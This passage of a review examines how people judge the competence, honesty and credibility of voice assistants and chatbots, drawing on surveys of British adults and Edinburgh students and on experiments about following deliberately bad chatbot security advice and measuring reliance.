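| Credibility of the news | 4.78 | 4.64 |

Participants thought both assistants fairly competent but were less sure that they told the truth, a difference of about half a standard deviation. A factor analysis separated the statements into the three expected groups. However, competence here meant skill at providing information, which is close to what the Yale psychologists called expertise, and participants did not rate whether Alexa could do tasks such as booking a train.

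Participants also rated the news higher than the truthfulness of the assistant that read it. They may have believed the report while doubting the assistant, especially since 79 per cent of those who heard Alexa, and 51 per cent of those who heard Google Assistant, thought the information came from somewhere else. But a report can also score well for being concise and well presented, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

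Belief in the news was the strongest predictor of both competence and integrity ratings, but only the third strongest predictor of benevolence ratings, after how likeable people found the company and how much they saw the assistant as a person rather than a thing. This makes sense because accurate news suggests that a source is well informed and truthful, but is weak evidence of whether it would try to help anyone.

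Because these ratings come from a single survey, they do not show which judgement came first. Participants all heard the same accurate reports, and they may have concluded from the news that the assistant was competent, or believed the news because they already thought the assistant competent. The researchers treated credibility as the predictor and competence as the outcome, but reversing the two would also have produced a link. Part of the link between credibility and integrity comes from the wording, since "gives truthful information" nearly repeats the question of whether the news was credible.

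To find the direction of causation, researchers would have to vary the accuracy of the news in one experiment and what people knew about the assistant's competence in another.

The study also dates from an early stage of the technology. Only 18 per cent of participants owned the assistant they rated, so most had little to judge it by besides a few videos and the reputation of Amazon or Google. The researchers expected reputation to matter less to experienced users. By 2022, voice assistants almost always named the source of their news. Chatbots now write their own answers, so a user who doubts a sentence often can't blame a newspaper for it.

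### Trust in accuracy, topic by topic

For *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. They asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT and told respondents to leave out Alexa and Siri. Each respondent rated six sources of information on two of six topics, so each topic has about 650 answers.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
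|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

More people trusted experts and online search than chatbots on every topic, and more trusted friends and family than chatbots on every topic except climate change. Fewer trusted newspapers and television, and fewer still trusted social media. However, search engines now show summaries written by AI, which blurs the distinction between search and chatbots.

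Enock and Margetts present the answers as trust in the accuracy of information, so the question is about credibility. The answers don't show whether people doubted a source's knowledge or its honesty. A respondent might distrust newspapers on elections because they take sides, and distrust a chatbot on relationships because it has never met the people involved. Accuracy is also an odd standard for advice about a marriage, and 31 per cent of people who used chatbots at least weekly turned to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support.

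The survey probably overstates how much the British public trusts chatbots. Its respondents came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research, and 93 per cent of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. In the Prolific sample, weekly users' odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other respondents, depending on the topic. If half of the other respondents trusted chatbots on a topic, odds four times as high would mean that 80 per cent of weekly users did.

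The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found much less trust in chatbots. In its international survey, 20 per cent of people trusted news from chatbots, while 37 per cent trusted most news most of the time. People therefore trusted chatbots less than the news media, the reverse of the British result. The large number of users in the British sample explains some of the difference, since 44 per cent of users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. But 44 per cent is well below the 63 per cent who trusted chatbots on elections. The wording may explain more of the difference. "News" suggests recent events, which a chatbot might have missed, while "information about elections" could include how to register to vote.

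### Students and ChatGPT

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science, and interviewed four. The students rated their overall trust in ChatGPT and seven qualities that might explain it. Perceived expertise had the strongest correlation with trust, at 0.55. The correlations were about 0.44 each for transparency, ease of use and low ethical risk, and 0.14 for human-likeness, which was not statistically significant.

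This fits the control room findings that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. But honesty was not one of the seven qualities in the survey. A student who trusted ChatGPT because it seemed truthful could express this only through related ratings such as transparency or ethical risk, so the survey can't show that competence matters more than honesty.

The students also rated how far they trusted ChatGPT with each of eleven tasks, which is closer to a question about competence. Summarising scored 3.05 out of 5, explaining 3.02 and coding 3.01. Finding references came last, at 2.19. Competence and credibility are hard to separate in this task, because an invented reference is both a failure at the task and a false statement. One student interviewed had stopped trusting ChatGPT with complex questions after looking up its references and finding that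 they did not exist.

Another student trusted ChatGPT to fix errors in code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". He doesn't have to believe what it says about the code, since running the program shows whether the repair worked. Bouyzourn and Birch suggest that students trust ChatGPT most with tasks whose results are easy to verify. This would explain trust in ChatGPT's coding better than trust in its summaries, because a student can check a summary only by reading the article.

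The students trusted ChatGPT least with references, but of all the tasks, trust in its references correlated most strongly with overall trust, at 0.31. Bouyzourn and Birch take this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. A simpler explanation is that anyone who trusts ChatGPT even with references probably trusts it in general, which could produce the correlation even if every student checked every reference.

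### Following advice without believing it

The trust people report may not match how they act. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) had 15 people set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot. The participants thought they were testing a new security assistant. Their five tasks were to choose a password, configure a firewall, set up antivirus software, decide whether to encrypt the drive and set the screen lock. They could ask the chatbot whatever they liked, and they changed the settings in a working copy of Windows.

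For the last two tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a chatbot they had trained to give bad advice, such as using passwords of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock. Participants trusted this chatbot in 11 of the cases the researchers could classify and distrusted it in 17. Yet they used its bad advice to complete 16 of the 30 tasks. The paper also reports that eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would make 20 tasks, so the exact rate is uncertain.

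The paper does not attribute the words in its title to any participant, but some participants made similar comments. One, who had never configured a firewall before, followed the chatbot's instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet. Both relied on advice they did not really believe, or at least seriously doubted.

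They may have done so partly because they felt they had to. Their written instructions were to set up the laptop based on the chatbot's advice, and they had no internet access to check it. One participant wrote, "I trust it because I was told to use it", while also calling its advice wrong. Lit and colleagues reply that an employee with a company chatbot would be under similar pressure. That is reasonable for an office, but someone at home with a search engine could more easily act on their doubts.

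One participant in the study ignored the chatbot's advice not to encrypt the drive, then asked the chatbot how to encrypt it and followed the directions, which were correct. This person relied on the chatbot's knowledge of Windows without accepting its judgement about security.

The trust ratings did not always distinguish between these. Another participant rejected the chatbot's advice to turn off the screen lock but raised the trust rating from 2 to 3, apparently because its directions to the setting were accurate. The questionnaire asked whether the chatbot's "instructions" were trustworthy, which could refer to the advice, the directions or both. Lit and colleagues suggest that chatbots should display advice separately from step-by-step directions, so that correct directions do not make bad advice more convincing.

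Another problem is that the researchers used comments and actions to decide whether participants who chose the middle rating of 3 had trusted the chatbot. Someone who gave a 3 and ignored the advice was therefore likely to count as distrustful. This makes trust and behaviour agree more closely than they would if trust were judged by ratings alone, so the true gap between them may be larger.

### Why reliance does not reveal its reason

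If three travellers each take the train that a booking assistant suggests, a log will show identical bookings even if their reasons differ. Suppose one thinks the assistant is good at finding connections. Another has no opinion about that but believes its statement that the 8.15 is the cheapest. The third doubts both its skill and its statement but doesn't want to check the timetable.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that researchers often count how many decisions agree with the AI. This count can greatly overstate the AI's influence. If a traveller takes the suggested train on 80 of 100 trips but had already chosen it on 70 of those 80, the suggestion changed at most 10 decisions.

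Most of the studies ask people for a decision before showing them the AI's advice, then let them revise their decision. Researchers can then look at the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. In these cases, the person should switch if only the AI was right and keep the original answer if only the person was right. Someone who does both consistently can tell good advice from bad, which a simple count of agreement would not show.

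This method measures whether people rely on the AI at the right times, but it still doesn't show why they rely on it. A traveller who switches to the 8.15 may have been persuaded by the assistant's record, by its explanation or by the prospect of finishing early. Raees and Papangelis note that people also weigh the effort of thinking against the value of a correct answer. People are less likely to accept bad advice about an email to their boss than about whether a stranger's social media post sounds positive.

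Researchers could test the effort explanation by making suggestions easier to check. If each suggestion had a link to the timetable next to it, travellers who were only saving effort would probably check more and follow fewer bad suggestions. Those who relied on the assistant's skill or believed its statements would have less reason to click. To tell these two groups apart, researchers would have to vary how well the assistant finds trains and how truthfully it describes them.

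The usual measures also fit chatbots poorly because they assume that each decision has a correct answer and that a person either accepts or rejects the advice. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter may keep the opening, rewrite the middle and delete a false claim about a degree. That person's reliance on the chatbot is hard to measure, and a single figure would not show that they trusted its style but not its facts. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or online workers, often on tasks that had little to do with their expertise.

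Ratings of trust predict reliance to some extent. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so differences in trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in reliance.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured different types of trust separately. Participants made a decision, talked to an AI and could then change their minds. Only trust in the AI's competence significantly predicted reliance. That result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.040), and a type of trust that narrowly missed the threshold could have a similar effect. The finding is a reason to measure trust in competence separately, but weak evidence that the other types don't matter.

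### Choosing a source and checking it

People who are free to choose do not always use the source they trust most. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more, because they were afraid of looking incompetent. One knew that AI makes mistakes but valued being able to check its answers "privately without anyone judging me". An experiment that assigns each student either a chatbot or a teaching assistant would not detect this, because no student has to seek out a person and admit to being lost. Enock and Margetts similarly suggest that people may choose a source they trust well enough over a better one that is harder to reach.

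Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. The team also ran an experiment with screenshots, in which people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Because many users check answers, the experiment probably exaggerates how often false answers mislead people who have a search engine, though survey respondents may overstate how much they check.

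In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and territories, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news. A little under half of these users, or 4 per cent of all respondents, said they often or always clicked through to the original source. Among people who clicked through, chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking a chatbot's answer can be routine rather than a sign of disbelief, because a user can compare it with another source in seconds, while users of older decision aids often had no way to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs or what they later decide. A user who asks "are you sure?" may be suspicious, careful or just curious,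 and one who says nothing may have left to check the answer elsewhere.

Surveys and experiments sometimes give different results. In the experiment by Yuksel and colleagues, an attractive face and voice raised people's trust in an assistant, but the Edinburgh students' ratings of human-likeness had little connection with their trust. Attractiveness and human-likeness are different qualities, and ChatGPT has no face, but people may also be unaware of such influences or reluctant to admit them. Experiments are better at detecting influences that people don't notice. The results on journalism also differ. Readers find an article slightly more credible under a journalist's name than a machine's, while the British respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television. Someone who dislikes most newspapers may still prefer a human byline on a particular article.

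Regular users of chatbots were more trusting of them in the British and international surveys, and the Edinburgh students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it 3.43 out of 5 for trust, compared with 2.85 for the others. This is hard to explain, because regular users have seen more of the chatbots' mistakes, and in experiments a failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it.

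Perhaps successes outnumber failures by enough to make up for each one affecting trust less, or users learn to ask for help only with tasks the chatbot does well. People who lose trust may also stop using chatbots, leaving only those who still trust them. A one-time survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that little is known about how people adjust to advice over repeated, natural conversations. Researchers could follow new users for several months, record which answers turned out to be wrong, and regularly ask users both what the chatbot is good at and whether they believe what it says. They would also have to keep surveying people who stopped using it.
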